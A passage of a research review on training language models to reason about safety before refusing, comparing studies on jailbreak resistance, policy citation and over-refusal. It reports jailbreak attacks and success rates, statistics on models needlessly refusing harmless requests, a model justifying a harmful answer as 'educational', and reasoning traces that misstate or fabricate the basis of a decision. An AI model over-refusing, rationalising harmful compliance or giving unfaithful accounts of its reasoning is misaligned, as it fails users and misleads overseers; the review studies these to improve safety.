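Detailed rules don't always make a model refuse more. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model repeatedly writes reasoning about safety rules and trains on it. When the researchers removed the general rules, needless refusals increased. The effect presumably depends on whether the rules explain when to help as well as when to refuse.

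### Rules in the prompt

Jin and colleagues also put the rules in the prompt of models with no added safety training. The prompt had to include the rules for all twelve categories because nobody knows a request's category in advance. A second prompt replaced these rules with the simple rule and cases. Both prompts included an instruction to write an analysis before the answer. The table again shows attack success.

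| Model | Attack | Request alone | Detailed rules | Simple rule with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PAIR | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PAP | 19.4% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | PAIR | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | PAP | 39.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 48.7% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

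The detailed rules made the chat models easier to jailbreak and the reasoning model harder to jailbreak. But the simple prompt had similar effects in most of the tests, so the rules can't be the main cause. The likelier cause is the instruction to analyse the request first, which both prompts contain. Replacing the detailed rules with the simple prompt lowered attack success by 3 to 12 points. The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on harmless requests.

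Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of forbidden categories makes a model neglect harms that aren't on the list. Their own example doesn't fit this well, because it involves violent crime, the first category on the list. Given the rules, the smaller Llama model concluded that a question about the techniques of professional killers broke none of them, and answered it. The rules also permitted "educational discussion" of the forbidden topics, and the model described its answer as "informative and educational". It seems to have used the exception to justify answering. RealSafe-R1's developers had similar trouble when they gave DeepSeek-R1 detailed policies.

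A detailed policy therefore gives a model more material to argue for either refusing or complying. A strong model may apply the exceptions correctly, as o1 apparently does, while an 8B model may misuse them. This would explain why OpenAI's results differ from those of Jin and colleagues, though nobody has tested it by giving the same policy to models of very different ability.

### Why bare refusals did so well here

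Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), which also trains a model to reason before refusing, did much better than bare refusals on unseen jailbreaks. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, however, bare refusals were the best training target in three of the four jailbreak tests. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

One difference is how much the models trained. Jin and colleagues report a single pass through the 500 examples in batches of 64, or about eight weight updates, at a low learning rate. The smallest SRG training set had 3,300 examples. A model can learn one fixed sentence in eight updates, but probably not a new way of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that long traces needed more training, or a higher learning rate, than short ones. On Deepthought-8B, training on detailed rules lowered attack success under PAIR by only four points,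 as we'd expect if the model had hardly changed.

The SRG data also contained several ordinary requests for every harmful one. A model trained on bare refusals still had to help with the ordinary requests, which disguised attacks often resemble. Jin and colleagues used no harmless examples, so nothing in the training discouraged their models from refusing whatever looked unusual. This would explain why their models resisted jailbreaks better and also declined more XSTest prompts.

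The starting models matter too. The main SRG experiment used base models that had never learned to refuse, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused more than 99% of plain harmful questions, so training on bare refusals only had to strengthen existing behavior. SRG itself added little protection against persuasion when applied to this chat model.

The teachers were also unequal. GPT-4o wrote the SRG traces, while Jin and colleagues' 8B models wrote their own. This difference matters because SRG's advantage had depended on a good teacher.

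A bare refusal may mean something different for Deepthought-8B than for other reasoning models. Deepthought first writes a structured series of reasoning steps, then uses them to produce its final output. In the sample outputs, the safety analysis appears in this final output, after the model's usual reasoning. If training didn't change the first stage, the model trained on bare refusals still reasoned about each request before refusing. The other two training targets then added a second round of reasoning, which gave the model another chance to reason its way to complying.

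These differences all favour bare refusals in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so the experiment doesn't overturn the SRG result. But it does show that training on traces that all cite the right rules can still protect a model poorly.

### Rewarding the right decision

Jin and colleagues went on to develop a method called case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), which replaces supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model sees the simple rule and cases, writes a trace and an answer to a harmful request, and receives the reward

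$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it complies,} \\ q & \text{if it refuses,} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ measures the quality of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. In their experiments, $q$ was simply 1 if the model wrote any reasoning before refusing and 0 if it wrote none. The researchers judged this good enough because the reasoning was generally sound whenever the model refused. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model kept training from changing it too much.

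Compared with fine-tuning on the same simple rule and cases, this lowered attack success on Llama under PAIR from 30.5% to 20.4%. On Deepthought, it lowered attack success only from 78.6% to 76.2% under PAIR, but from 31.1% to 23.0% under PAP. Over-refusal fell to 10.9% and 8.8%, slightly below the level before any safety training, and mathematics and general knowledge scores hardly changed.

The reward doesn't refer to a policy, so rewarding compliance with written rules can't explain the improvement. The model was rewarded for reaching the right decision after some reasoning of its own. In Wei and colleagues' experiments too, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from rewarding the decision.

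Penalising bare refusals isn't enough by itself. Jin and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation to train the models to prefer a reasoned refusal to a bare one for the same request. Needless refusals fell, but the models resisted jailbreaks less well on StrongREJECT than after ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoned refusals.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that uses a written policy. Across three models, the average rate of harmful responses differed by about half a point or less between the two methods. But the models trained with reinforcement learning answered up to six points more of the XSTest prompts and scored between 3.5 and 5.6 points higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The training method changed as well, so the policy may not have caused these gains. The comparison still suggests that the training method affects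 usefulness more than safety.

### Checking the reasoning and changing the rules

Supporters of citing policies claim advantages besides higher safety scores. Guan and colleagues say that reasoning over explicit policies makes alignment easier to interpret and lets a developer distinguish more precisely between helping, refusing and giving a safe partial answer.

The best evidence for this comes from *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026), which trains a model to name the kind of risk in a request, look up the action that the current policy assigns to it, and take that action. When the model fails, the trace shows whether it named the wrong kind of risk, looked up the wrong action, or failed to do what the policy required, so a developer can correct that step.

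The researchers also removed the labels and the lookup but kept the ordinary reasoning. Helpfulness rose by 10.0%, safety fell by 3.3%, and a score combining the two fell by 11.4%. This comes closer to isolating the effect of an explicit policy than the STAR-1 comparison does, because both versions of the model reason. But it tests a fixed procedure for getting from a risk to an action, which a model could learn without quoting any rules. Checklist reasoning has a similar structure.

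A citation helps someone checking the trace only if it is accurate. After Jin and colleagues trained Deepthought-8B on detailed rules, it correctly refused a request about smuggling rifles but cited a ban on weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary safety test would count this as a success. A person reading the trace would notice the error, which is an advantage of including the citation, but the error also shows that the model hadn't learned the rules very well. The trace must also reflect how the model reached its decision, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) warns that traces are sometimes misleading or fabricated.

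The other claimed advantage is readiness for changes to the rules. OpenAI calls its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, "a living document". Guan and colleagues expect the company's policies to keep changing, and argue that training models to follow the current ones precisely is good preparation for future ones.

Memorised rules are harder to change than rules in a prompt, because the developer has to retrain the model. Deliberative alignment makes this easier by generating its examples automatically, so a developer can replace the policy that the teacher sees, generate new traces and fine-tune again. Fine-tuning an 8B model on a dataset the size of STAR-1 takes about 45 minutes on eight GPUs. But updates are easier because the teacher is shown the policy, so they would be just as easy if the traces never quoted it.

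A model could instead look up the rules when it needs them, so the developer only has to edit a document. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains models to do this. To test whether the lookup helped, the researchers made a second dataset with similar content but no lookups, replacing phrases such as "I should retrieve the relevant safety policies" with "According to my safety guidelines". Models trained on this version balanced safety and usefulness less well and had the lowest reasoning scores at all four settings tested. The researchers conclude that keeping the rules separate from the reasoning protects reasoning skill. But they also removed two penalties from the reinforcement learning, so the wording of the traces wasn't the only difference.

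*On Deliberative Alignment* points out that better knowledge of the rules doesn't help when the rules are wrong. It compares the method as a whole to telling someone to slow down and consult the manual of regulations, which works only if the manual reflects what its writers wanted.

### An experiment that would isolate citation

The rewriting step in the *Beam Model Technical Report* suggests a direct test. One teacher, with the policy in view, would write a trace and an answer for each request in a set of harmful and harmless requests. A second model would then rewrite each trace in two versions, one that quotes the relevant rule and one that gives the same reasons and reaches the same decision without mentioning a policy. Both versions should go through this model and come out at about the same length, so that neither rewriting nor length could explain a difference. The teacher would write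 a third set of traces without ever seeing the policy. Comparing that set with the version without quotations would show what the teacher gains from the policy.

The researcher would train several copies of a model on each set and test them on XSTest and on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The tests would have to be larger than most in this literature. Reliably distinguishing an attack success rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 700 prompts per model, if the responses are independent.

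The same models could also test the claim that learning a policy's wording makes the policy easier to update. The researcher would reverse one rule, so that the policy permitted something it used to forbid, and count how many new examples each model needed to follow the new version. If the claim is right, the model that quotes the rules should need fewer examples. But it might need more, because it would first have to unlearn the old text.

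## Do chat models benefit from reasoned refusals?

A reasoning model already writes a trace before every answer, so safety training only has to change what the trace contains. Because a chat model doesn't write a trace, either the reasoning becomes part of the answer the user reads, or fine-tuning has to teach the model to reason before answering. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. One experiment found that chat models became safer when the traces were removed, while others found that giving reasons made them harder to jailbreak or less likely to refuse harmless requests. Whether the reasons come before or after the refusal seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning.

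### The same data with and without traces

Wang and colleagues trained three reasoning models and three chat models on STAR-1's 1,000 examples, then repeated the training with the traces deleted. The table gives the average share of safe responses over four tests.

| Model | Before training | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
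| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, chat | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Training with the traces, rather than without them, made all three reasoning models safer and all three chat models less safe. The chat models scored at least 98% on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench either way, so the difference comes from the other two tests, WildJailbreak and a set of toxic prompts from real conversations. On WildJailbreak, the Llama chat model gave 32 unsafe responses out of 250 after training with traces and one after training without them. The smallest chat model scored nearly the same either way.

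Wang and colleagues found that every chat model scored higher on all four tests after training with traces than before. The traces taught the models less than plain answers did, but they didn't make the models forget how to refuse. The results therefore don't support the researchers' suggestion that traces disrupt the safety habits a chat model has already learned, a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. The models may have lost other skills, but the comparison covers only safety.

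The results also fit a simpler explanation: traces help most when a model has the most to learn about refusing. Deleting the traces lowered the reasoning models' safety scores by 36, 14 and 5 points, with smaller drops for models that started with higher scores. The chat models all started above 80% and gained between 1 and 6 points from the deletion. Since every chat model started out safer than every reasoning model, the experiment can't separate the effect of a thinking stage from the effect of earlier safety training. Testing a reasoning model that already refused reliably would help separate them.

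Training also lasted only 40 weight updates, in which the chat models had to learn both DeepSeek-R1's style of thinking and its judgements about safety. The R1-distilled models already wrote in that style.

More seriously, the comparison doesn't measure over-refusal in the chat models. STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Even the examples without traces give reasons for refusing. In one, the answer declines to help find witnesses to a crime and then explains that threatening people is harmful. Another experiment suggests that putting the refusal before the reason, as this answer does, makes a model refuse too much.

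### Splitting a refusal in two

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides each refusal into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on 1,024 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the 256 refusals to create the different versions used for training, keeping the original wording where it could.

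The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after training on each target. Higher is better for XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless prompts that look harmful. Lower is better for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain plain harmful requests, and for the last column, which averages compliance across four jailbreak test sets.

| Target | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Jailbreak tests |
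|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% | 25% |
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% | 21% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% | – |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% | – |
| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% | – |

Moving the statement from the start of the answer to the end raised compliance with XSTest prompts from 39% to 60%, and removing it raised compliance to 71%. A specific rationale ("counterfeiting money is illegal") worked better than a general one ("this kind of behavior is illegal").

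The other base models followed the same pattern. They complied with 65% to 75% of XSTest prompts when trained on the rationale alone, against 37% to 49% when the statement came first. Kim and Kim also found the pattern in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and when they put example refusals in a base model's prompt instead of training the model on them.

Leaving out the statement may make a model slightly less safe. The rise from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct is only four prompts out of 100. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses instead of Llama-3.3-70B, the gap between the two targets was at most two points in any of the four models. But with 512 safety examples, Mistral-7B complied with 12% of these requests after training on rationales alone, compared with 3% when the statement came first.

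On the jailbreak tests, training on rationales helped, and adding statements to them gave no further benefit. Mistral-7B complied with 27% of the prompts after training on statements alone, 15% after training on rationales alone and 16% after training on both. Rationales helped two of the other models less and did not help Qwen2.5-7B. Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), which trained base models on much longer reasoning, also beat bare refusals, by wider margins.

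The XSTest figures probably exaggerate the harm that statements do. Kim and Kim's judge counted any answer containing a refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if it went on to help. For example, one model, asked how to shoot a goal in football, apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave useful tips. The judge will therefore count more refusals from a model trained to begin with an apology than from one that isn't, even when both give the same advice. With a looser judge, the rationale-only model's measured compliance rose from 71% to 81%, but Kim and Kim don't report the same check for the models trained on statements.

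### Why the first words matter

An answer with the same two parts teaches different things in different orders. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the statement and $r$ for the rationale. With the statement first, the loss is

$$-\log p(s\mid x)\;-\;\log p(r\mid x,s),$$

and with the rationale first it is

$$-\log p(r\mid x)\;-\;\log p(s\mid x,r).$$

When the refusal comes first, the model has to predict it from the request alone, which it can do by responding to alarming words. When the reasons come first, the model has to begin with something specific to the request, and the refusal is then easy to predict. Training on the rationale alone removes the refusal statement's term from the loss.

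Kim and Kim looked for this difference in the models' first words. They measured entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of its next word and grows as the probability spreads over more words:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

On AdvBench, the Llama model trained with the statement first had an average entropy of 0.04, so its opening was almost certain. The rationale-only model had an entropy of 1.11, equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely words. Low entropy on harmful prompts is expected because the statement-first model learned to start nearly all its refusals the same way. Its low entropy on the harmless XSTest prompts is more worrying, at 0.25 compared with 0.84 for the rationale-only model.

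They also blanked out one word of a prompt at a time to see which words most affected the model's uncertainty, then sorted the results by hand. For 79 XSTest prompts, the model trained with the statement first depended mainly on risky words in 48 cases and on uninformative words in 24. The rationale-only model depended on meaningful parts of the prompt in 78 cases.

Kim and Kim tested this more directly by changing the training data for one word at a time. They chose five words that appear in both harmful and harmless requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, they started from the rationale-only data and added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 examples whose request contained that word. They tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. Compliance on questions containing the chosen word fell by 6 to 28 points in all 20 combinations of model and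 word. Some of the effect spread to questions containing the other words. In the Llama model, compliance on "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was attached to "money", and to 42% when it was attached to any of the other four words.

An opening that isn't a refusal can still make a model refuse safe requests. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the Llama model's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%. They apparently added the phrase only to the safety examples, so it worked as a label for requests the model shouldn't help with. In one output, the trained model thanked the user for asking how to fix a cracked pipe, warned that pipes could be dangerous and recommended a plumber. Replacing the usual apology with 15 different refusal statements raised compliance, but only to 55%. The fixed thought in DirectRefusal has the same weakness.

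More data made the problem worse for statements but not for rationales. The table shows the Llama model's compliance on XSTest.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

If the number of ordinary requests stayed at 1,024, harmful requests rose from a fifth of the data to two thirds. As that share rose, the model trained on statements refused more of everything that looked suspicious. The rationale-only model hardly changed, although its data shifted in the same way.

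The length of the rationale doesn't explain these results. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement (an average of 98 characters, compared with 89). The Llama model then complied with 74% of XSTest prompts, slightly more than with the full rationale, and with about the same share of harmful requests. The longest target, which combined the rationale and the refusal statement, caused the most needless refusals. Telling the trained models to think step by step before answering also made little difference, so training affected their behavior more than a general instruction to reason did.

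Changing the target had little effect on general skills overall, with averages over six tests differing by at most about two points. Scores on GSM8K changed more. Qwen2.5-7B solved 82% of the problems after training on statements and 69% after training on rationales, while Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 58% with statements to 65% with rationales.

These results are for base models learning to refuse. The released chat version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of the XSTest prompts and 7% of the AdvBench prompts, so training on 256 well-written rationales came close to matching its balance between helping and refusing. But a safety-trained model has already learned its own opening phrases, and nobody has tested whether training only on rationales would remove them.

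### A check before every answer

*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* starts from chat models. Its method, Safety Chain-of-Thought (SCoT), trains the model to summarise what the user wants, check the request against eight categories of harm, and give a verdict before responding. This is much like checklist reasoning, except that the reasoning is part of the visible answer.

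The harmless examples begin the same way, with a "no" for every category, and then give the chat model's original answer. The opening therefore doesn't reveal whether the request is harmful, unlike "Thank you for asking!" in the previous experiment. The summary is meant to make the model judge the aim of the request rather than its wording, which can hide that aim.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 5,000 harmful requests and on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of them in slang, dialect and several persuasive styles. The baseline used the same refusals, rewritten requests and harmless examples, but without the reasoning. The first three rows below are averages over 23 attacks with fixed prompts, such as translations, misspellings, role-play and instructions not to refuse.

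| Attack and training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 23 fixed attacks, no added training | 41% | 11% |
| 23 fixed attacks, refusals without reasoning | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 23 fixed attacks, SCoT | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| PAIR, refusals without reasoning | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR, SCoT | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, refusals without reasoning | 88% | 0% |
| GCG, SCoT | 38% | 0% |

The GCG attack searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. It was the only attack that still often succeeded against SCoT, and it did so only on Mistral.

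Training on refusals without reasoning achieved most of the reduction in compliance on the fixed attacks. Adding reasoning prevented most of the remaining compliance, especially on translated requests. The Llama model's compliance fell from 25% without reasoning to 3% after SCoT on requests in Malayalam, and from 23% to 2% on those in Tamil. One possible explanation is that the model's summary restates the request in English. Compliance with the persuasive styles, most of which resembled the training data, was already low without reasoning, so reasoning could reduce it only slightly.

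SCoT's effect on over-refusal is unknown, because the researchers tested only mathematics and general knowledge. Scores were almost the same with and without the reasoning. When they left out the harmless examples, both models scored zero on both tests and complied with almost no harmful requests, as a model that refuses everything would. Milder over-refusal wouldn't show up on these tests. XSTest would be a good way to check for it, because SCoT's category check could either clear a harmless question about killing a Python process or give the model a reason to refuse it.

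The researchers also tried three prompts that told the original chat models, with no added training, to examine the request before answering. These cut the average success rate of the fixed attacks to 4–6% for Mistral and 3–7% for Llama, about as low as training on refusals did. But Jin and colleagues found that prompts asking for an analysis made chat models easier to jailbreak with PAIR and PAP. Two of the three SCoT prompts required an explicit choice between rejecting the request and proceeding, which might explain the difference, since reasoning in SRG also worked much better when it ended in a firm decision.

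### Teaching a chat model to think

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, trained chat models to write a full reasoning trace before answering. An R1-distilled 70B model wrote traces and answers for 52,000 ordinary requests and 520 harmful ones from AdvBench. After each step, it added a tag marking the step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. A guard model then corrected the tags. The training target for a harmful request is therefore a tagged trace followed by a tagged refusal.

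Training combines ordinary fine-tuning with a second loss on the tags. If $t^+$ is the correct tag and $t^-$ the opposite one, this loss for a single tag is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\log p(t^+)-\log p(t^-)\bigr) = -\log\frac{p(t^+)}{p(t^+)+p(t^-)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The right-hand side shows what it does: it treats the tag as a choice between two options and penalises the model for giving weight to the wrong one. The tags are too few to carry much weight in ordinary fine-tuning.

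Across six chat models and three attacks, this lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench by an average of 56 percentage points. PAIR's success rate, which had ranged from 38% to 66%, fell to 11% or less. However, as in PreSafe's tests, these prompts came from attacks on other models, so they were easier to resist. On HarmBench, PAIR and another strong attack still succeeded about 10% of the time.

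Zhu and colleagues did not train a version on bare refusals, so they can't say how much of this improvement came from reasoning. Their closest comparison is a version trained on the traces without the tags. On Llama-3-8B, the traces alone stopped PAIR completely. Weaker models depended more on the tags. Jailbreak Chat's role-play prompts succeeded against Vicuna-7B 92% of the time before training, 82% after training on untagged traces and 37% with the full method. Untagged traces probably let the model describe a risk without acting on it, as DeepSeek-R1's unedited traces did.

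The tags depend on the model's judgement, which can be wrong. A trained model accepted a user's claim that a post about how criminals could attack cash machines was educational, so it wrote the post and tagged its paragraphs as safe. It also refused a question about how to "strangle" options, a standard trading strategy, because the word made it suspect market manipulation.

The second failure is part of a wider pattern. On XSTest, the trained Llama and Vicuna models refused more harmless prompts than before, while the Qwen and Mistral models changed little. Qwen2.5-14B's rate of full compliance with these prompts rose by 4.8 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the Llama result to the many refusals in those models' earlier training. Their general claim that the method avoids over-refusal holds for only some of the models, even with 100 harmless examples for every harmful one.

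### Reasons first, or the verdict first

SCoT and Reasoning-to-Defend both put the reasons before the final decision, as SRG does. Kim and Kim's experiments suggest why that might help, but they also show that a chat model can benefit without a separate thinking stage. It can instead open with one sentence about what is wrong with the request. This is a much smaller change for a developer who doesn't want the model to write a visible checklist before every answer, even a simple one like a recipe.

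These findings conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, most clearly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on SCoT's reasoning made this model harder to jailbreak than training on refusals alone, whereas training on STAR-1's traces made it easier. The form of the reasoning may explain some of the difference. SCoT's check is short and nearly identical each time, so a chat model can learn it quickly. STAR-1's traces are long and varied, and the model was trained on 5,000 of them, counting repeats, compared with at least 15,000 harmful examples for SCoT.

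The harmless examples may matter more. In the SCoT experiment, both versions of the model also had to answer thousands of ordinary requests, which limited how much either could improve by refusing everything unusual. There was no such limit with STAR-1 or with Jin and colleagues' data, which may have made bare refusals look better than they are in the same way. When all the examples are harmful, targets that begin with the refusal efficiently teach a model to refuse indiscriminately, which raises its score on a safety test.

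Kim and Kim trained a Llama base model on data with the same format as STAR-1 without traces, and it refused 61% of the harmless XSTest prompts, even though the data included four ordinary requests for every harmful one. A chat model starts out better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it might resist this effect. But until someone runs XSTest on Wang and colleagues' chat models, the models' near-perfect safety scores are weak evidence that chat models do better when trained on refusals without reasons.

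## Does the visible reasoning decide the answer?

Training a model on reasoned refusals may make it safer because learning to predict the reasoning improves how it represents harmful requests, or because writing the reasoning leads it to a better decision on each new request. Several experiments from 2026 found that the written reasoning often affects the decision, but mostly through its opening sentences. On many prompts, the model already leans towards refusing or complying before it writes anything.

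### Predicting the answer from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora examined four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and several thousand harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Four guard models voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

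The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from each model's internal activity at the first token of the trace whether the model would eventually refuse. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier that saw only the first word did little better than chance, so the information was in the model's internal activity and not in its choice of word. Probes at earlier positions did poorly, except near the end of the prompt.

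The probe shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that the model has already decided. The probe may partly be detecting the type of prompt. For example, gpt-oss-20b declined 58.1% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench collection but only 3.0% of those in CoCoNot. A probe that could tell the two collections apart would predict many of the refusals, even if the model needed its reasoning to reach each one. To find out what the trace contributes, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

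### How soon the outcome settles

Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut them short at various points. They then sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. If $q$ is the share of those answers that are refusals, the disagreement among them is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, and it fell further with longer portions. A value of 0.2 is roughly what we'd see if 95% of the answers from each shortened trace agreed.

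The researchers conclude that the rest of the thinking mostly continues what the opening began. But their measure compares the answers from one shortened trace with each other, not with the answer after the full trace. A model that always refused after 20% of its thinking and always complied at the end would score zero at both points. The measure also can't show whether the opening of the trace settled the outcome or the prompt already had.

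They also compared the models with thinking on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Thinking made gpt-oss-20b refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, and it generally made the other three models comply with both more often. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

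Thinking therefore changed the outcome for as many as 30% of prompts, but mainly by raising or lowering a model's caution about everything. This gives developers little reason to expect longer training targets alone to improve a model's judgement. It is also consistent with the near tie between long and short reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### Changes of stance that leave the answer alone

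Many traces appear to go back and forth between refusing and complying. Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes of stance affect the answer. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral.

Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one change of stance. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace before the change and 100 from the trace after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

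This test could have missed small effects. With 100 answers in each group, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant. But a reversal from mostly refusing to mostly complying would be obvious.

These results give developers reason not to choose training traces by how thoughtful they look. A trace that weighs both sides at length may teach the model to write doubts that have no effect on its answer. The researchers suggest rewarding real deliberation instead. Developers could look for it by running the same before-and-after test on candidate traces and keeping those in which a sentence improves the decision.

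### Six training methods on four models

Ri and colleagues also retested six training methods: STAR-1's policy-citing traces, R1-Act's short verdicts, ThinkSafe's self-written traces, RAPO's reinforcement learning, SafeKey and STAIR. SafeKey supplements STAR-1 with extra training on the sentence where the model recognises the danger. STAIR trains the model to prefer the better of its own attempts at safety reasoning. The table gives the results for three of the models.

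| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Phi-4-Reasoning: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | gpt-oss-20b: harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 35.8% | 45.3% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 52.7% | 33.5% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-Act | 57.0% | 37.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
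| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 55.4% | 53.4% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% | 38.8% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

No method reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any model. Most reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal, as ThinkSafe did on Qwen3-8B. On Olmo, RAPO cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%. Some methods increased both on some models, as R1-Act and RAPO did on both Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b.

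These results are less discouraging if we subtract the over-refusal rate from the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. On Qwen3-8B, this gap grew from 7 points before training to 25 after ThinkSafe and 30 after RAPO. A developer might well prefer the trained model, but the wider gap doesn't prove that it became better at telling the prompts apart. The gap is near zero both for a model that complies with nearly everything and for one that refuses nearly everything, so becoming moderately cautious can widen it even if the model's judgement doesn't improve. But on Phi-4-Reasoning, RAPO turned a gap of 14 points into one of −9, which means that the model refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

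ThinkSafe was the only method that reduced harmful compliance on all three models in the table, and it never narrowed the gap. This favours training on traces the model writes itself, especially if it has already had safety training. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, and the model refused far less after fine-tuning on STAR-1's 1,000 refusals. STAR-1's traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and probably disrupted the model's existing safety reasoning.

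The harmless prompts were also harder than those in most earlier tests. Ri and colleagues took them from OR-Bench's hard subset and similar collections. Before training, gpt-oss-20b declined 58.1% of the OR-Bench prompts but 7.9% of those in XSTest, where ThinkSafe had found almost no increase in needless refusals. A method that adds few needless refusals on XSTest may therefore cause many on requests nearer the borderline.

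The retest also has a weakness. The researchers kept each method's published settings, which may not suit every model, but they trained STAR-1 with larger batches than its developers used. Five passes through 1,000 examples therefore gave between 8 and 20 weight updates, compared with about 40 in the original experiment.

Training didn't clearly increase the traces' influence on the answer either. After training with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own traces, changes of stance became rarer, including those that affected the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use another model's traces, made the outcome harder to predict from the first token and largely preserved the number of changes that affected the answer. Training on another model's traces may leave more of the decision to the reasoning, but it didn't reliably produce better decisions.

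### When a different trace gives a different answer

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found that the reasoning trace can greatly affect the answer. They gave 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts to four models: Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and two R1-distilled models. They sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

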